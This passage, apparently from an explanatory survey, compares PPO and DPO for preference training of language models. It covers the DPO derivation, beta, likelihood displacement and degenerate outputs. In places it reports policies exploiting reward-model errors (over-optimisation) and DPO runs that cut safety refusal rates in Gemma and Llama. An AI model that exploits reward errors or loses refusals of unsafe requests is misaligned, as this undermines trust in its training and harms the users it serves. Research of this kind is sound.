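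But an algorithm that works only within a narrow range of settings is still fragile. Maity (2026) writes in *SAFE* that RLHF with PPO often needs restarts and extensive tuning because of entropy collapse, drift in the critic and sudden changes in the policy. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested several related methods under aggressive settings, and all the standard ones collapsed to well below the original model's performance. Cautious settings can avoid this, but they usually require more samples to reach the same result.

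Tuning is less effective against over-optimisation. A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop limits how far the policy exploits the reward model's errors, but doesn't correct them. A long, stable run can give the policy more time to exploit those errors.

Bad tuning explains narrowing less well than it explains other forms of collapse. When β is small, the optimal policy is itself narrow, so a better optimiser only brings the trained policy closer to that narrow optimum. Raising β did not prevent the loss of variety in Kirk and colleagues' otherwise successful experiments.

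## How DPO replaces the reinforcement learning loop

PPO needs fresh samples, a reward model and a critic because it searches for the best policy by trial and error. The RLHF objective also has an exact solution, π*, which is the reference model reweighted by e^(r/β) and divided by a normalising constant Z. This formula is impractical to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy. It works out the reward for which the current policy would be optimal, and trains the policy until this reward predicts people's choices.

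### From the optimum to a loss

The derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the optimum for a prompt x:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β · ln Z(x) cancels:

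P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β · ln( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · ln( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The earlier three-response example confirms this. When β is 1, ln Z is 1.21. Response A has a reward of 1.0, and β times its log-ratio is −0.21. Response C has a reward of 2.0, and β times its log-ratio is 0.79. Both values are 1.21 below the true rewards, but they still differ by 1.0, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on that difference.

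The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and looks for parameters that make the labellers' choices probable. The loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ( β · ln( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · ln( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by β · ln(π_θ / π_ref), called the implicit reward. One network therefore serves as both the language model and the reward model.

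In principle, the substitution loses no generality. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, any reward function has a matching policy whose implicit reward differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This difference changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

Each update takes a batch of stored response pairs and computes the log-probability of each response under the policy and the reference model. Only these two models need to be in memory, and software can compute the reference probabilities in advance. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs and a β of 0.1 by default, or 0.5 for summarisation. When the supervised model behind a dataset was unavailable, they made a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which brought it closer to the data.

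### The gradient and its weight

Let m be the log-ratio margin, the amount by which training has favoured the preferred response over the rejected one:

m = ln( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − ln( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

The gradient of the loss is then

∇loss = −β · σ(−β · m) · ( ∇ ln π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ ln π_θ(y_l | x) )

Training moves against this gradient, which pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(−β · m) is the weight of the pair. It equals the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice, so pairs in the wrong order count most. With β at 0.1, the values are:

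| Margin m (nats) | Predicted chance that people prefer y_w | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 38% | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts at a margin of 0, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so small changes per token can produce a large margin. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the margin reaches 50 nats if the log-ratio rises by an average of 0.125 nats per token in one and falls by the same amount in the other, which changes each token's probability by roughly an eighth.

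The fading weight keeps well-separated pairs from dominating training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a simpler method without the weight could make the language model degenerate. Such a method can keep lowering the log-probability of a rejected response without limit.

But the weight never reaches zero. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO's loss keeps widening the margin in ever smaller steps. They contrast it with a related method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), whose loss they write as (β · m − 1)², where m is the margin. With β at 0.1, IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 10 nats, so training reduces larger margins.

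### What happens to each cause of collapse

DPO generates no text during training, so when the policy starts to favour a response, that response does not become more common in the training data. In the earlier example of two correct answers and a wrong one, the policy gradient raised the common correct answer's logit six times as much as the rare one's. Suppose a DPO dataset pairs each correct answer with the wrong one equally often. If every answer has its own logit, the first update raises both correct answers' logits by the same amount, whatever their probabilities, so the common answer stays six times as likely as the rare one.

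A real dataset is less balanced. If its responses come from the reference model, the common answer appears more often and gains probability faster at first, but this imbalance in the data does not grow as the policy changes. If labellers choose each correct answer over the wrong one 90% of the time, the loss is at its minimum when both correct answers have gained by the same factor, which brings the ratio back to six. If the labels are unanimous, the loss has no minimum, and the ratio can stay above six.

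This protection comes from the fixed data, not from the DPO loss itself. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also ran DPO on responses from the latest policy, which brings the sampling loop back. They also explain that PPO and GRPO use noisy samples to estimate how to raise the reward, whereas DPO can calculate the relation between two stored responses without that noise. However, no theory guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

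DPO also has no separate reward model to score new text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) lists PPO's scoring of unfamiliar responses as one of two main explanations for over-optimisation. PPO would reinforce an overrated stock phrase each time it appeared in a new response, but the phrase affects DPO only through the few stored pairs that contain it.

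DPO does not correct errors in the preference data. If labellers favoured long answers, it can learn to write long answers. Like a separate reward model, DPO's implicit reward relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent every set of preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference implies a reward gap of 1, so A must lead C by 2, and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 73%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error.

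DPO's implicit reward may also generalise less well. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which its accuracy was on average 3% lower than a separate reward model's across five unfamiliar settings. DPO stops the repeated search for reward errors, but the preferences it learns are not necessarily more accurate.

DPO does not need a critic because it compares two responses to the same prompt, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels, as Z did. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues interpret β · ln Z as a measure of the prompt's value under the reference model. Leaving this term out of PPO's reward does not change the optimum, but it can make the gradient noisy. A network can be trained to estimate the term, but that training can be difficult.

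DPO has no critic, so it avoids misleading advantages and rewards that fade before they reach the early tokens. However, it also cannot isolate the faulty part of a response. Xiao, Wang and colleagues note that if a long chain of reasoning contains one mistake, DPO penalises the whole response. GRPO has a similar weakness, which contributed to some of the collapses in search agents.

DPO also avoids the failures of PPO's probability ratios. It does not need to correct for which policy generated a response, so it uses neither these ratios nor clipping. It does use log-ratios between the policy and the reference model, but these affect the weight on each pair's gradient only through a sigmoid, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1. One program can compute all the probabilities, which removes the mismatch between sampling and training software. A learning rate that is too high can still damage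 the network.

DPO does not fix an objective whose optimum is narrow, and it has no term that rewards variety for its own sake. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest possible DPO loss is the optimal KL-regularised policy for the best-fitting reward. With a small β, that policy can be as narrow as PPO's target.

### What the reference anchor means

Both methods use the reference model to restrain the policy. PPO applies its KL penalty to responses the current policy generates, whereas in DPO the reference model appears only in the margin m, the difference between two log-ratios for a stored pair. The DPO loss does not depend on either log-ratio alone or on any response outside the dataset.

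Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and the dataset compares only the first two. Here are two policies that DPO cannot tell apart:

| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Rejected response | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Another good response | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.040 |
| Gibberish | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| Margin m (nats) | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
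| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| KL divergence from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.15 | 5.9 |

Both policies make the preferred response five times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss. PPO would sample gibberish from Policy 2 nine times in ten, and the KL penalty would apply each time. The DPO loss permits an extreme case like Policy 2, but ordinary training need not produce it, because training starts from the reference model and the model's parameters affect all its responses at once.

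According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), DPO keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities fairly close to the reference ratio but does not keep each probability close to its reference value. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that, even with unlimited comparisons, the policy with the lowest loss can assign arbitrary probabilities to responses that the data does not cover. Wills and colleagues add that both responses may become less likely while their ratio shifts in favor of the preferred one. The preferred response may also remain less likely than the rejected one if it started far enough behind.

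Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make the contrast with PPO precise. The best policy under PPO's objective must do at least as well as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. Its own penalty therefore cannot exceed the reward it gains. If all rewards lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R, so

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≤ 2R / β

With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit on KL divergence from the reference model is 20 nats. This limit applies to the optimal policy, so a failed PPO run can exceed it. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward has no upper bound. Song and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can be accurate on the reference model's responses while the policy's KL divergence from that model is infinite. This requires a response to which the reference model assigns zero probability. Language models don't assign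 zero probability in practice, so the divergence is finite, but it can still be very large.

They tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds a true KL penalty to the DPO loss. The policy generates responses for this penalty, but nobody has to label them. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

| Model and method | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
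| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

An added penalty is expected to reduce the divergence, so the higher win rates are more informative. They suggest that some of DPO's drift did not improve the summaries.

DPO's anchor works best near the starting point. For small margins, Tang and colleagues approximate the loss as

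loss ≈ 0.693 − β · m / 2 + β² · m² / 8

The second term rewards a larger margin, and the third penalises a large difference from the reference model in either direction. The gradient of the KL divergence also comes from a squared log-ratio, but one averaged over the policy's own samples instead of the dataset. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments with IPO's squared loss, the dataset penalty and the KL divergence moved together when β was large, but were much less closely related when β was small and the policy moved far from the reference model.

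According to Raheja and Pochhi (2026) in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the difference is that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. Even at the lowest loss, the constraint holds only if the dataset covers the relevant responses.

### Why β and early stopping matter

In PPO, β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence, while in DPO it determines how far the policy must move to express a given preference. If 75% of people prefer one response, the implicit reward gap should be ln 3, or about 1.1. That requires a margin of 1.1 nats when β is 1, 11 nats when β is 0.1, and 110 nats when β is 0.01. A smaller β also makes the weight fade more slowly as the margin grows. At a margin of 50 nats, the weight is 0.007 when β is 0.1 but still 0.38 when β is 0.01.

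These target margins exist only if the data includes disagreement. Many datasets have one label for each pair, so the preferred response wins 100% of its recorded comparisons. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. Similar pairs with opposite labels can limit the margin, but otherwise its size depends on how long training runs.

Tang and colleagues measured the combined effect of β and training length on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained policies for 20,000 steps and tested them every 2,000. For DPO, a β of about 1 gave the best overall results. With β at 0.01, policies easily drifted far from the supervised model and their summaries got worse, while a β of 100 kept them too close to that model to improve much. The KL divergence also changed with the number of steps within a run, so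 stopping earlier could partly make up for a smaller β.

The best point to stop training can come very early. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter summarisation models with DPO and two related methods. When β was small, most runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then the KL divergence kept growing and the win rate fell. Extra passes can increase the drift from the reference model. Song and colleagues trained DPO and HyPO for five passes, and HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did.

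DPO's training loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little relation between a model's win rate and either its loss or how often its implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. Both measures are computed on stored responses, while the win rate depends on the responses the policy generates. DPO needs no sampling to compute its updates, but choosing β and a stopping point still requires sampling answers to new prompts, judging their quality and measuring the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

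## How DPO-trained policies degenerate

A policy trained with DPO can still degenerate into writing nonsense, even though DPO has no sampling loop or critic that could fail. The DPO loss compares two stored responses, and it can keep falling while both lose probability to responses that are not in the preference data.

### A counterexample with three responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues constructed a very simple case. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives y1 and y2 a probability of 0.5 each and never produces y3. The dataset holds one comparison, in which y1 beats y2. If the policy gives y1 a probability of a and y2 a probability of b, the equal reference probabilities cancel, and the DPO loss is

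loss = ln( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when b is 0, for any positive a. A policy that always answers y1 reaches this minimum, and so does one that gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. PPO's objective rules out the second policy because any probability on y3 makes the KL divergence infinite. In a slide version of the argument, Xu and colleagues give y3 a learned reward of 10, against 1 for y1 and 0 for y2, and the best policy under PPO's objective still always answers y1.

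They also prove that every policy that is optimal for PPO under a best-fitting reward model minimises the DPO loss on the same data, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not optimal for PPO. DPO can therefore reach any policy that exploits the reward model's errors, as well as others.

The counterexample depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models never assign. Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. The DPO loss is unchanged, and the policy that mostly answers y3 still minimises it. PPO's optimum can now include y3 as well. With rewards of 1 for y1 and 0 for y2, the formula for π* gives these probabilities for y3:

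| Learned reward of y3 | Probability of y3, β = 1 | Probability of y3, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 92% | Almost 100% |

PPO can therefore degenerate in this way too, especially when β is small. But a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 has a KL divergence of 6.0 nats from the reference policy, so the learned reward of y3 must be high enough to outweigh a penalty of 6.0 · β. The DPO loss does not penalize this shift towards y3 at any β.

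Whether DPO training ends up there depends on the network. If each response had its own logit, an update would raise y1's logit, lower y2's by the same amount and leave y3's unchanged. From this starting point, y3 would become even rarer. With shared parameters, however, an update for one pair can raise the probability of an unrelated response. Xu, Fu and colleagues tested this with small networks, using eight prompts, eight responses and only a few of the possible comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept them rare.

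### More responses than comparisons

Any realistic dataset has the same gap. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 possible responses of 200 tokens, but a preference dataset often has only two for each prompt. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues describe DPO as a regression with far more unknowns than data points. Many policies therefore share the lowest loss, and some of them put most of their probability on responses outside the data.

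In one example with contradictory labels, one labeller prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody has compared y3 with anything. If the reference model gives y1 and y2 equal probabilities, any policy that also gives them equal probabilities minimizes the loss. The probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 could be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The best margin here is zero, so DPO's tendency to widen margins without limit does not explain why y3 can gain probability. Even a loss with a definite target for the margin does not determine the total probability of y1 and y2.

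A reward model trained on the same comparisons is just as poorly determined, but PPO's KL penalty limits the effect on the policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues illustrated the result for DPO with a small artificial task in which each "response" was a path through a branching tree. They fine-tuned a network on the preferred path and then trained it on a single comparison. The compared paths became less likely, and paths outside the data gained substantial probability. This happened with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops changing once the margin is large enough.

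Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If t is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, that response contributes π_ref · t · ln t to the KL divergence. The quantity t · ln t is zero when t is 1 and reaches its minimum of about −0.37 when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. In a full KL divergence, taking probability from one response raises t for another, and the total never falls below zero. When the penalty covers only the dataset, lowering t from 1 towards 1/e for those responses reduces the penalty, and moving the probability to responses outside the dataset adds nothing back.

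Under this weaker objective, every compared response ends with at most 37% of its original probability if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet when the data contains only two of 10^940 possible responses. The result does not prove that DPO training must end this way, because the same loss also follows from the original objective with its full penalty.

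### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The summarisation runs described earlier, which peaked within a quarter of a pass when β was small, came from a larger 2024 experiment by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model and then fell as it moved further.

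The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to over-optimisation under PPO also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fits about equally well, so the success of Gao's curve is weak evidence that PPO and DPO fail in the same way.

The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest for a given β and started to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models, the largest, degraded less and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Smaller models also relied more on length, as their implicit reward for new summaries followed the number of tokens more closely than that of larger models. Correcting the loss for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

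Collecting fresh responses doesn't necessarily prevent such a decline. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) flipped one label in ten, and the win rate of iterative DPO fell from 61.5% in the second round to 59.7% in the third. With clean labels, it kept rising.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO training can make a preferred response less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Several groups reported this in 2024, including Pal and colleagues. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, trained on the same 100 preference pairs for 1,000 passes. The table gives the average log-probability of a whole response, in nats:

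| Pass | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses grew by 117 nats, even though the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61. Training would normally stop sooner, but the preferred responses had already fallen by 33 nats by pass 100.

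The cause is interference between the two halves of the update. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. DPO moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so a small step changes the log-probability of the preferred response in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive this expression in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. The dot product is large when the two responses depend on the parameters in similar ways. If both gradients point in the same direction, with a length of 1 for the preferred response and 2 for the rejected one, the push against the rejected response is stronger. The preferred log-probability then falls by 1 unit and the rejected one by 2, so the margin still improves by 1.

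Razin and colleagues trace the interference to how a language model represents text. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector W, and the token's logit is the dot product of W and h. If only h changes, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h along W_No − W_Never. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

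A made-up example with two numbers per token shows how "Yes" can benefit. The first number stands roughly for how strongly the token expresses negation. W_No − W_Never is (−1, 1), and h moves by exactly that amount:

| Token | W | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

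"No" is now about 39 times as likely as "Never", up from 5 times, so the loss has improved. But the difference between a mild negation and a strong one points away from negation altogether, and the model now usually answers "Yes". The probability of "No" does not fall immediately and is still 0.80 a tenth of the way through this step. Jian and colleagues saw the probability of the preferred response rise slowly and then fall when they trained a small Qwen model, and *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that handle images and text.

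Razin and colleagues found this behaviour in real models. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. After brief supervised training on the preferred answer, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
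|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

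A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but the harmful shifts occurred when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings. Because each run used one prompt and one-token answers, long responses and conflicts between training examples cannot fully explain these shifts.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each response, giving S_w for the preferred one and S_l for the rejected one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

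CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

This score is the earlier gradient expression with its sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the preferred response will become less likely. They tested it by training models on groups of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The preferred responses lost more probability as the score rose, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. Pal and colleagues had suspected that pairs differing in only a few words caused the drop, but word-level similarity did not predict it in these tests. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

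### Where the lost probability goes

When a response loses probability, others must gain it. If every response had its own logit, lowering a rejected response's logit would multiply the probabilities of all the responses outside the pair by the same factor, so the most likely of them would gain the most. Suppose the preferred response starts at 0.1, the rejected one at 0.5, and two others at 0.3 and 0.1. After an update that moves the pair's logits by 1 in opposite directions, the two others rise to 0.35 and 0.12.

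Shared parameters can make this concentration much stronger. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from almost every response to the one that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that the probability of already unlikely responses can fall most sharply. DPO can therefore narrow a policy without a sampling loop, and the response that gains probability may not be one that anyone preferred.

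Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to the question "11 × 12 = ?" from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, then ran DPO with five correct answers as preferred responses and five wrong ones as rejected. They left the model's most likely answer out of the data. As intended, the correct answers became more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but the omitted answer also became more likely. DPO can therefore reinforce a model's most likely answer when it is wrong, even if no comparison in the data supports it. The experiment used one question and one small model, and Razin and colleagues caution that it is hard to predict in general which responses will become more likely.

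Two chat models refused unsafe requests less often after DPO training that was meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and DPO trained it to prefer refusals. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and probability moved to answers that complied. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on new requests. Unfamiliar data doesn't explain the failure, because the models wrote the answers themselves.

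### When a decline is harmless

A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong. In the usual procedure, supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses comes first, so they resemble typical samples from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that their average log-ratio is then approximately

average of ln( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) ≈ −KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ )

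Any real change to the policy, even an improvement, makes this KL divergence positive and so lowers the average. In their summarisation runs, the win rate rose at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after the likelihood of those responses dropped below a certain point.

This argument explains why some decline is normal, but it doesn't guarantee that the probability moves to good responses. The average log-ratio can be the same whether a model replaces a good summary with a better one or replaces a refusal with harmful instructions.

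The decline can also look worse than it is because a few tokens cause much of it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured the log-ratio of each token after DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most values lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in a response was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probability of every other token stays the same, so a large drop may only mean that the policy has stopped using one word. Im and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often improves a model's answers while lowering the likelihood of the preferred ones.

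### Broken code and lost formats

A shift in the model's outputs is more likely to do harm on tasks with strict rules, such as programming. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-34B on CodeContest, using the dataset's correct and incorrect programs as preference pairs. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each test problem. The researchers checked these against public tests, then ran ten of them on the hidden tests. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. After one pass of DPO, the model solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code.

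This is the clearest published case of DPO destroying a usable policy. It fits the counterexample because a program must be right in every detail, and almost all the programs that could gain probability are broken. But the experiment did not isolate the cause, because the programs in the pairs came from the dataset and may have been unlike the model's own code. DPO improved chat models in the same study, so the result does not generalise to every task.

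A study from 2026 offers a closer look at how β affects such failures. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. The model had to answer with two numbers in square brackets. GRPO gave a reward of −1 to any answer in the wrong format. The table shows how often each trained model used the right one:

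| β | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to its fixed dataset, because DPO can penalise only the malformed answers in that dataset. GRPO samples answers from the policy during training, so it penalises a new kind of malformed answer as soon as the policy starts producing it.

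DPO may have failed partly by not teaching the format, as well as by eroding it. DPO's gradient is proportional to β, so the standard loss would not change the model when β is 0. The zeros in the first row may therefore describe the models before training. The larger model also did badly at a β of 1, where it should have stayed closest to its starting point. Both results would make sense if that model rarely used the format to begin with, given the short prompt used in training. When Stylianou and colleagues ran DPO on models that GRPO had already trained, the larger model kept perfect formatting in four of five configurations.

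DPO can also reduce degenerate output when the dataset includes examples of what to avoid. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), three kinds of input made a model repeat itself in 13% to 60% of cases. DPO training on examples of repetition lowered the rates to between 0% and 2%, although each test used only 25 to 30 cases.

### Changing the loss or the data

In the summarisation experiments, IPO's fixed target for the margin kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same β and reduced over-optimisation. It does not prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues also found with IPO.

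A more direct remedy adds a supervised term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − λ · ln π_θ(y_w | x)

The extra term, which Pal and colleagues, among others, proposed, grows whenever the preferred response becomes less likely, and λ sets its strength. In the refusal experiments, it prevented the fall in refusal rates. Its weakness is that it keeps raising the probability of the preferred response even when that probability hasn't fallen.

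Im and colleagues instead hold the pair's combined probability steady. In their example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data prefers B to A. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 has learned this preference. So has one with 0.02, 0.12 and 0.86, and DPO gives both the same loss. The added penalty is

λ · ( ln( pair's total under the policy / pair's total under the reference model ) )²

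The penalty is zero for the first policy and 2.6 · λ for the second. For long responses, the method uses an average probability per token. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, by more than 20% in relative terms, and scores on general benchmarks by more than 9%. The method also adjusts the DPO loss for response length, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain.

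Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which changes the KL divergence from which DPO derives its loss by replacing t · ln t with (ln t)² / 2. The new function is lowest when t is 1, so moving probability away from responses in the dataset no longer reduces the penalty. The loss works like DPO with a separate β for each response, equal to β / t, which grows as the response becomes less likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO overall.

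None of these losses uses samples from the policy, so they constrain the probability of responses outside the data only indirectly. HyPO's penalty on sampled responses, described earlier, does so directly but requires generating text during training.

Filtering the data can work better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding the supervised term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the rates. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers. In 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO and cited this filtering result.

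Xu, Fu and colleagues found a similar benefit on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. A Llama-2-7B model trained on general instructions and then with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86, because the policy could no longer learn from those pairs which of two safe answers was more helpful.

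## What direct comparisons of PPO and DPO show

PPO can fail on the same tasks as DPO, so DPO's failures do not make PPO the safer choice. Researchers have compared the two by training the same model on the same data with each method. Which method does better depends on whether they measure stability, the quality of the best policy or the variety of its answers.

### Early head-to-head tests

At first there was little evidence on whether PPO or DPO worked better. Lambert considered the question open in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, published about a year after ChatGPT's release. He argued that the open models Zephyr and Tulu owed their success with DPO more to good data and careful settings than to the algorithm. PPO did slightly better in a comparison by Nvidia, but the DPO learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ was high compared with more successful runs, some of which used 5 × 10⁻⁷.

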